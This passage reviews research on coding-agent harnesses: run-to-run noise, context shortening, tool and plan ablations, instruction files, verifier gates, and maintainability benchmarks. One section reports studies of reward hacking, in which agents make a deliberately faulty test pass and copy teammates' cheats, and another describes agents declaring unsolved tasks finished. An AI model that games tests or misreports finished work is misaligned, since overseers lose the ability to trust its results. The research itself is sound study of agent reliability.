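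Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the fluctuations in pass rate to real changes in the software, because 87.7% of tasks had the same outcome in both runs. The other 12.3% still add considerable noise. If about 6 of 50 tasks change outcome between runs, the standard deviation of the pass rate is about 3.5 points for one run and 2.5 for the average of two. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then differ by about 10 points by chance alone, compared with the 16 observed.

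The rise in tokens is much clearer. The later releases began with an 8% longer prompt and made 18% more calls to the model. Because the harness resends the history with each call, 18% more calls can raise token use by about 39%, and the longer prompt brings the increase to at most 50%. Something else, such as longer tool results, probably accounts for the rest of the rise.

One harness release raised token use by 52% while the pass rate stayed at 26%. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the model received tool output. The release passed all of the project's automated tests. Keeping the model fixed is a limitation because developers may have designed later releases for newer models.

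### Harnesses that suit one model and not another

The sharpest reversals come from scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, many with raw or imperfect experimental data. It ran each of four models in both Claude Code and Codex.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
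|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |

The average difference across the four models is −0.1 points, so almost all of the variation between the two harnesses comes from the interaction between model and harness. Another model graded the work against expert-written rubrics, which adds some noise. But GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 scored higher in Claude Code in all three subject groups, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher in Codex in all three, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

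Matching the harness to the model may still bring only a modest gain. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some of their tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by no more than 0.14. A team that already uses a sound harness would probably gain more from a better model. In Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

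### What these benchmarks leave out

Each of these experiments starts with a defined task and a ready-made way to score the result. In ordinary work, someone has to decide what the agent should do and write a test to check whether it did. A benchmark therefore already supplies much of what the planners, feature lists and evaluators in Anthropic's designs are meant to provide.

Most of the tasks are also short. Annotators estimated that only 3 of the 492 SWE-bench tasks in Liu and Han's study would take an engineer more than four hours. Claude Code compacted its context in 8 of 45 runs in the only set for which Liu and Han report this. Features that help an agent resume a project after several days could hardly improve the score, and no later task depended on the quality of the agent's earlier code.

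The agents worked in disposable environments with nobody to answer a permission prompt or review a patch. Harness-Bench gives a score of zero for prohibited actions such as disclosing sensitive data, but the SWE-bench comparisons score only whether the tests pass. In those comparisons, a harness gains no points for blocking dangerous commands and loses points if it blocks a harmless command the agent needed. The nearly equal pass rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are therefore no evidence about which is safer to leave running on a developer's computer.

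## Experiments that change one part of a harness

To learn which parts of a harness help, researchers change or remove one part, keep the rest fixed, and run the same tasks again. Comparing whole harnesses can't show which part caused a difference. Two harnesses may also pass the same number of tasks because each has one helpful part and one harmful part that cancel out.

### Shortening the history

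*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one coding harness. The control sends the model the full conversation at every step and ends the run when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. The other configuration shortens old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of long older ones, cutting the oldest most. It also checks for stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way, and prompts the model to try something else.

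Lewis ran both configurations on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and allowed 480 seconds per attempt.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening and stall response |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, 34 tasks passed only with the shortened history and 5 only with the full one, a difference too large to be due to chance. In the widest, fewer than 1% of runs filled the window, so shortening the history could help very few of them. On 316 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, shortening the history raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a tight window. In the wide window, 101 were solved with the full history and 99 with the shortened one.

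FeatureBench, a third benchmark, was a partial exception. With the wide window, the agent fully solved 5 of 183 tasks in each configuration, but shortening raised the average share of failing tests that a patch fixed from 24% to 31%. Those runs used different versions of the harness, so this gain is less certain.

With the full history, widening the window from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens added 59 solved tasks. Shortening and the stall response together added 29 in the small window. They did not save any work, because the model took twice as many turns in runs that would otherwise have stopped early. The control was also easy to beat because it ended the run when the context was full, while most commercial harnesses compact the context and continue. Lewis ran each task only once per configuration and did not test the two changes separately. Still, the same settings also helped three other models,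 including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared four ways of managing context with leaving it unmanaged. They built a harness with replaceable parts and ran four models in 176 combinations of setting, model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified with a 32k-token window, the four methods scored an average of 35.7 points higher than no context management. The advantage fell to 15.9 points at 64k, 5.5 at 96k and 2.7 at 128k. The four methods had similar success rates. The cheapest on average removed old tool output first and asked a model for a summary only if the history was still too long, much as OpenCode does.

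Two of the methods also stored the removed output so that the agent could fetch it back. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered this option, no agent used it, and adding it to simple removal did not improve success. These models rarely used stored output to recover lost details, though a complete log outside the context window, like the one Anthropic describes, may still help with crash recovery.

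### Tools and plans

Fan and colleagues then removed parts of the harness at the widest window. In one test they removed the written plan, which the harness shows the model at every step. In another they removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving the model with a command line. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full harness | Without the plan | Command line only |
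|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

With only a command line, the largest Nemotron model solved slightly more tasks than it did with additional tools, at less than half the cost ($1.11 per task instead of $2.33). It tended to combine several operations in one command. The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its command-line-only runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

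Mistral's result shows that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it will work without editing tools. Mistral was the best of the four models with the full harness, but without the editing tools a third of its runs ended before it had changed any file. Removing the tools also removed an automatic check for errors after each edit, so the missing tools may not account for the whole drop. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral did slightly better with only the command line.

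*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Pass rates did not differ significantly when the agents were given different sets of tools. The cheapest set depended on both the agent and the kind of task.

The plan helped the smallest Nemotron model because it kept it from stopping early. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 28% with one. For the two strongest models, the plan cut costs by about 30%, mainly because they spent fewer steps rechecking finished edits. Their success rates fell by 2 points or less, so most of those checks were probably unnecessary. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once, and they tested plans and tools only with the 128k window.

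### Repository instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested repository instruction files with four agent-model pairings. It used 300 existing SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files.

Model-generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. Agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more.

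Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 with one, and Codex passed 30 of 51 without and 29 with. This is weak evidence by itself, because an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The near misses Khatri inspected are more informative. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead of renewing the login token before it expired. No fact about the repository would have corrected this design mistake.

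One warning did seem to help. The file for a project called opshin says that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern only after examining the results, and it is based on five tasks.

Both studies scored the agents with hidden tests of behaviour, which would not catch a broken rule like the one in the online shop example. The results are therefore stronger evidence against long repository descriptions than against short lists of conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project's README does not already cover.

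### A gate with missing evidence

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured what gates add to customer-service agents. It used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change database records. Im tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 tasks under four gate settings, running each combination three times, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

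The first setting had no gate. In the second, a verifier model checked each proposed change but only recorded its objections. In the third, the agent could revise a rejected change twice, after which the harness let the last version through. Only the fourth setting blocked a change that still failed the check, and it then ended the conversation. Im counted how often agents changed a record when they should have changed nothing, for example by cancelling a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the customer to cancel.

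Without gates, this happened in 60 of 540 conversations, 58 of them on airline tasks. Im compared each conversation without gates with its counterpart under the fourth setting. On airline tasks, GPT-4.1 made a forbidden change only without the gates in 9 pairs and only with them in 9. For GPT-4.1 mini, the counts were 11 and 4. In the shop, where there was little to prevent, GPT-4.1 correctly made or withheld a change only without the gates in 17 pairs and only with them in 4.

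The result for the shop had a p-value of 0.030, which would normally count as significant. But Im ran eight tests, and if the gates had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 34% of the time. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.24. After the correction, no effect of the gates, good or bad, was significant. The sample was too small to rule out a real benefit for GPT-4.1 mini.

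The records of individual conversations revealed a flaw in the verifier, which received only a digest of the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the digest was still longer than 6,000 characters, the harness reduced it to eight messages. In one conversation with the shop, the status of an order appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The verifier therefore rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending, and the harness ended the conversation. In another, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected a valid cancellation and return, and the agent gave up.

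About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of the airline's, which is consistent with the worse performance in the shop. Im confirmed the flaw in two conversations but did not measure how many it affected or rerun the experiment with a repaired verifier. The study is therefore a fair test of this gate but provides little evidence about a gate that receives the facts it needs. Anthropic's action classifier can work without tool results because it mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, whereas checking a rule about pending orders requires knowing the order's status.

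Im also had models grade finished conversations. Two people had labelled 120 of them and found 11 with a forbidden change. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest grader, passed 6 of those 11 (55%) and failed 11 of the 55 fully correct conversations (20%). When Im added the company's policy to the grader's prompt, it caught all 11 conversations with a forbidden change but failed 40 of the 55 correct ones (73%).

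A simple rule that used no model caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. It failed a conversation if the task called for a change and none occurred, or if a change occurred that the task did not call for. Someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule does not check whether the content of a change is correct.

### Removing parts of Anthropic's harness

The evaluator in Anthropic's March harness had better evidence than Im's verifier because it operated the application it was grading. Anthropic found that the value of this harness's parts changed with the model. With Opus 4.6, the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without the sprints that had divided up the job for Opus 4.5. Without the planner, however, the builder started coding directly from the short request and produced an application with fewer features.

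Even with Opus 4.6, the evaluator found serious gaps in the music program. After the first round, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the second, it reported that the record button did not record anything. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

This evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few builds, so it can't show how much each part added. The engineer had also told the planner to be ambitious, so a longer list of features is unsurprising.

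*Harness^2* (2026) reports results for a different harness, OpenCode, using Gemini 3.5 Flash on coding, web and office tasks. An improved version scored 80.8 on average, compared with 72.4 for the original. Removing the added prompts lowered the score only to 79.3, but removing the skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work, lowered it to 75.5. Some parts of a harness can therefore still make a clear difference for a recent model.

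### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents share their work, one agent's bad solution can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

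In the first 14 experiments, all the agents used the model GPT-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling teams that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

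When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. After Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The harness still placed the cheats in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. The reviewer's false-accept rate was below 1%, compared with the 10% assumed in the earlier calculations, but those calculations treated rejected work as harmless apart from having to be redone. In this experiment, the rejected work gave other agents a working method for passing a test that honest code could not pass. A harness could delete rejected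 work from the record, though Vaid did not test whether that stops the cheating from spreading.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that had been accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% without warnings and to 12% when honest agents posted them. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

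The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting with an empty context removed most of the difference.

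These rates come from problems that no agent could pass honestly, so they do not measure how common cheating is in ordinary work. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spread in a different setting, after training some agents to cheat. Cheating also led the systems to assign more tasks to the agents that cheated. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in these tests, so a model's good record in one experiment may not hold in another.

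### Whether better models make harnesses unnecessary

Some researchers expect harnesses to matter less as models improve. The best evidence for this comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which gave agents up to 24 hours to build models for machine-learning competitions. The largest gain came from letting the language model run commands and edit files itself, instead of only writing code for the harness to run. Once the model could do this, none of the more elaborate parts tested produced a significant improvement.

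On 14 of the competitions, a single agent session won a medal 55.7% of the time. The medal rate was 45.2% when the agent was encouraged to delegate work, 52.4% with three parallel agents, and 33.3% with parallel agents that could message one another. On a larger set of competitions, the single session with the model GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published harnesses. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, one of the published harnesses did better on average than the single session, though the difference could be due to chance.

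Coding benchmarks show a similar trend. In the scores that Guo and colleagues collected, the best and worst harnesses were 20 points apart with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent was less than one point behind the much larger OpenHands. Those scores come from separate reports, and the older model's range is wider partly because it ran in more harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that the advantage of larger harnesses over mini-SWE-agent shrank as models improved, although not smoothly in every model family.

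The competition study's result is evidence against elaborate additions to a sound basic harness, but none of this shows that a model can do without a harness. The single session in that study ran in OpenCode, with extra tools for managing long jobs and recording submissions, and the harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped.

Anthropic argues instead that better models change where a harness helps. A new model makes some parts unnecessary but also makes harder tasks feasible, and new combinations of parts become useful for those tasks. The evaluator fits this view, since it helped only near the limit of what the model could do. The two positions are compatible, because a part should help less on a fixed set of tasks as models learn to solve them without it, but may still help on harder tasks. None of these studies tested this directly by running successive models with and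 without one part on tasks of increasing difficulty.

A larger model does not always make up for a poor harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested very small models, up to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses, and the same harness performed best at every size. The models often ended a run normally without producing anything, and a harness that interrupted repetitive behaviour turned some of those empty runs into finished work. These models are far weaker than commercial ones, so the result is weak evidence about the newest agents.

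*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that parts that make up for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while parts that manage context or separate roles do not obviously depend on how strong the model is. The experiments support this better for context than for roles. Any model needs help when a task outgrows its context window, but extra agents added no measurable benefit in the competition study.

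Limits on what an agent may do differ from other parts of a harness because a more capable model can do more damage if something goes wrong. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps login credentials where code running in the sandbox cannot reach them. Giving the agent credentials with narrow permissions would be simpler, but it relies on an assumption about what the model could not do with them, and that assumption becomes less safe with each new model.

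## Tests of whether agents can build on their own code and stop when work is done

Most of the experiments so far score an agent on a single task and then discard its code. In a real project the code stays, and later changes build on it. Code is maintainable if people or agents can change it later without much effort and without breaking it. A passing test suite can't show that code is maintainable, because tests check only behaviour that somebody has already requested.

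### A program that works until the third request

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use the example of a tool that searches source code. The first request is to find exact text or simple character patterns in Python files. An agent could meet it with a short loop:

```
for file in files_ending(".py"):
    text = read(file)
    for rule in rules:
        for match in find_text(rule, text):
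            print_match(rule, file, match)
```

The second request adds JavaScript and C++ files. The agent only has to add to the list of file extensions and make it possible to set which languages each rule applies to.

The third request is to search code by structure. The pattern `save($X)` should match any call to `save` with a single argument, including `save(order)` and `save(merge(a, b))` but not `save(a, b)`. Text search has trouble distinguishing the last two calls because both contain a comma and they differ only in how their brackets are nested. The tool now needs a parser for each language to turn code into a tree of its parts. The loop passes plain text to every rule, so the agent must either rewrite the loop or add a second search path. If it adds a second path, the fourth request (automatic corrections) and the fifth (three more languages) affect both.

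An agent that had written a separate component for each language could simply add the parsers to those components. Both versions pass the same tests after the first request, and the short loop would be the better choice if the third request never came. Maintainability depends partly on what people ask for next, so researchers measure it by making further requests.

### SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems of this kind, with three to eight stages each and 196 stages in all. In each stage, the agent starts a fresh session with the new request and the existing code but no record of earlier conversations. The requests describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses how to structure the code. The agent cannot see the tests. The study covered 15 models in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

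No agent finished a problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 29 of 196 stages (14.8%). To solve a stage, it had to pass all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. It passed the stage's own tests 28.1% of the time, and the tests for behaviour that the request explicitly described 66.8% of the time. The 14.8% figure is harsh because a fault in one stage also makes every later stage fail until the agent fixes it, and nobody tells the agent about the fault.

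Newer models have raised these scores only slightly. On 21 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, having solved 32 stages (16.3%). It had solved only three more than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on the stages' own tests, at 32.1%. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

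### Measuring how code declines

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch or loop. Each function has a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the total weight of the functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, and three functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 120 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. If the agent splits the large function into several simple ones, erosion falls to zero although the program does the same thing.

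Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 12 lines are both, its verbosity is 88/200, or 0.44. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, close to the values in these two invented examples.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function first read command-line options with a standard Python library. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop that had a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

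For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and found average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19. In samples of up to 30 commits from each project's history, erosion rose in 53% of the projects with enough data. It grew about a fifth as fast from one sample to the next as it did from one stage to the next in the agents' code. GPT-6 Astra has since reached a verbosity of 0.16 on the leaderboard, below the human projects' average, but its erosion was still 0.56.

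The human projects are a loose comparison. They are maintained libraries and tools, many with long histories, whereas the agents built small programs from scratch in a few stages. The amount of work between two sampled commits also isn't the same as in a benchmark stage. No human developers attempted the 36 problems, so nobody knows how much their code would have eroded.

### Why better prompts did not stop the decline

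Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that asked for better code. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, averaged over all stages.

| Prompt | Stages solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
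| List of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The code started out tidier but usually got worse at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last when it was given the list of bad habits. GPT-5.5 solved fewer stages with either prompt than with the plain request. For the other two models that Orlanski and colleagues tested this way, the drop in stages solved was smaller or absent.

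The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. From the second stage on, the list of bad habits came with an instruction to focus "only on adding in the new features", which discourages an agent from reorganising old code. But the planning prompt included an instruction to tidy the code at every stage, and the decline continued. Neither prompt enforced its instructions, so a stronger test would use a linter that rejects overly complex functions, like the custom linters OpenAI's team uses.

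It is also unclear how much harm the erosion did. It had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02) and a correlation of 0.17 with that stage's cost. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but later stages involve larger programs, so part of that rise would probably occur with well-organised code too.

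### The same task on agent code and on human code

Researchers isolate the effect of inherited code by giving an agent the same task twice, on code written by an agent and on code written by people. Patel, Hou and colleagues did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, deleted the contents of the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite those functions. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the benchmark task. An agent with the same model then attempted that task on both the rewritten and the original code.

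Across 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), agents did worse on agent code in 12, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes, at 4 points, and largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.

In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those cases it was the human-written one. If authorship made no difference, this share would be about 50% and would rarely exceed 55% by chance. The evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest, because the four models attempted many of the same tasks.

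The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.8 times as high when the agent's first version had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with an empty value. The existing tests did not cover such cases, so both versions passed. The length and complexity of the agent's first version did not predict these failures. A model that examined the failures linked a change in input checks or error handling directly to the failing test in only about a fifth of them, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

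### Inherited failures or untidy code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested two reasons an agent's code may hinder later work. Its structure may be poor, or it may already contain faults that nobody has repaired. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once on their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs in total.

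Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own code than on the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Variation between reruns is an unlikely cause, because on the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. When all earlier tests also had to pass, agents succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own.

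Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed earlier tests when the new task began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Difference on the new task | New task and all earlier tests passed: developers' code | Agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

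The pairs with inherited failures account for about 92% of the shortfall on new tasks (1,349 × 7.6 out of 1,349 × 7.6 + 647 × 1.4). The 1.9% figure is less informative because the agents couldn't see the earlier tests and had no instructions to repair old faults, so they were bound to leave most of those faults in place.

A fault in an agent's earlier code can make it fail a later task. In one case, an agent working on a project that reads patches had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The same agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it copied the line-splitting and failed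 again.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the inherited-failure explanation. Code that fails earlier tests may have other flaws too, and Pan and colleagues did not isolate the failures by fixing only those and repeating the next task. For code that passed the earlier tests, the 95% interval for the new task runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so poor structure could still lower results by a few points. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and a typical change affected 17 lines. Bad structure may do much harm only in larger programs or after more than three changes.

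This result can be reconciled with CodeThread, where the agents' code had passed all the existing tests and still led to worse results. Code can pass those tests and still behave differently from the original in situations they don't cover, as the altered error handling did. In a similar case from SWE-Maintain, an agent made a scheduling library work with Python 3 by replacing an outdated name only where the task used it, whereas the developers had redefined the name for the whole file. The agent's version passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code in the project relied on the developers' definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the third task.

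Neither study found that the usual measures of untidy code predicted failure. In SWE-Maintain, none of six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted whether it would hinder the next task. Both comparisons probably favour the human code somewhat, because developers wrote the later changes and many of the tests for their own version, and the models may have seen that version in training.

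The inherited failures in SWE-Maintain persisted because nobody reran the earlier tests between changes. A harness could rerun them automatically and return any failure to the agent that caused it, while the repair is still small. CodeThread's gap appeared in code that had already passed such a check, so it would affect supervised projects as well as unattended ones, unless a reviewer noticed the changed behaviour. Neither study had a supervised condition, so they don't measure how much a human reviewer would help.

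Other benchmarks also suggest that agents break code that used to work. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on evolving projects and found that they struggled particularly to avoid such regressions. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in *SWE-Milestone*, which chains 98 milestones.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Another way to judge code is to ask the people who would maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. The main analysis covered changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

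Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed those tests.

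Some of the rejections concerned style or project conventions. In others, the change broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so the benchmark's tests had missed a functional fault. A team that relied only on those tests would have accepted all of these changes.

The study concerns agents' first drafts, whether or not anyone supervises them. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

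Newer benchmarks build maintainers' standards into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode*, published by Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, describes a set of 150 tasks with two kinds of criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet or a maintainer would refuse it outright. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and the remaining criteria count towards a weighted score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with maintainer-written criteria covering correct behaviour, regressions, style and project conventions.

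When FrontierCode first appeared, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

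Scoring design as well as test results can change which model ranks first, so a team that looks only at test results may choose the model whose code needs more rework. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives each model two scores, one for basic solutions and one for solutions that also meet design requirements. GPT-5.5 led on basic solutions with 56.8%, against 46.5% for Claude Fable 5. With the design requirements, Fable 5 led with 29.1%, against 15.9% for GPT-5.5. About 63% of Fable 5's basic solutions therefore met the design requirements, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's.

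### Stopping too early and doing too much

Agents are often wrong when they decide that a task is finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Its decision to submit therefore gave no information about whether the work was correct.

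A gate would make that model's submissions much more reliable. With the 10% false-accept rate and 5% false-reject rate assumed earlier, about 88% of the work that passed the gate would be correct. The model's false confidence matters most in unattended work, where the next agent may build on the result before anyone has checked it.

Agents in SlopCodeBench also stopped long before they ran out of time. GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each stage. At that pace, even an eight-stage problem takes about 48 minutes, and the limit on each run was two hours. Although its instructions were to write a program that "100% solves the specification", GPT-5.5 passed all of a stage's own tests less than a third of the time.

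More reasoning does not reliably fix this. Snorkel AI lists three recent models at two reasoning settings. The table shows how many of the 196 stages each model solved at each setting, and the cost per stage.

| Model | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29, $1.33 | 32, $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30, $1.25 | 26, $2.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28, $0.99 | 25, $4.17 |

Together, the three models solved 83 stages at the higher setting and 87 at the lower one, and the higher setting cost two to four times as much. The differences in stages solved are small enough to be chance. The comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-6 Astra ran in two versions of Codex and the leaderboard does not list the prompts. Still, there is no sign that the extra spending produced more working programs.

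In SWE-Maintain, 28% of the cases with inherited failures arose because the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. An unattended sequence continues anyway, and the next agent works on code that is missing a feature it hasn't been told to add.

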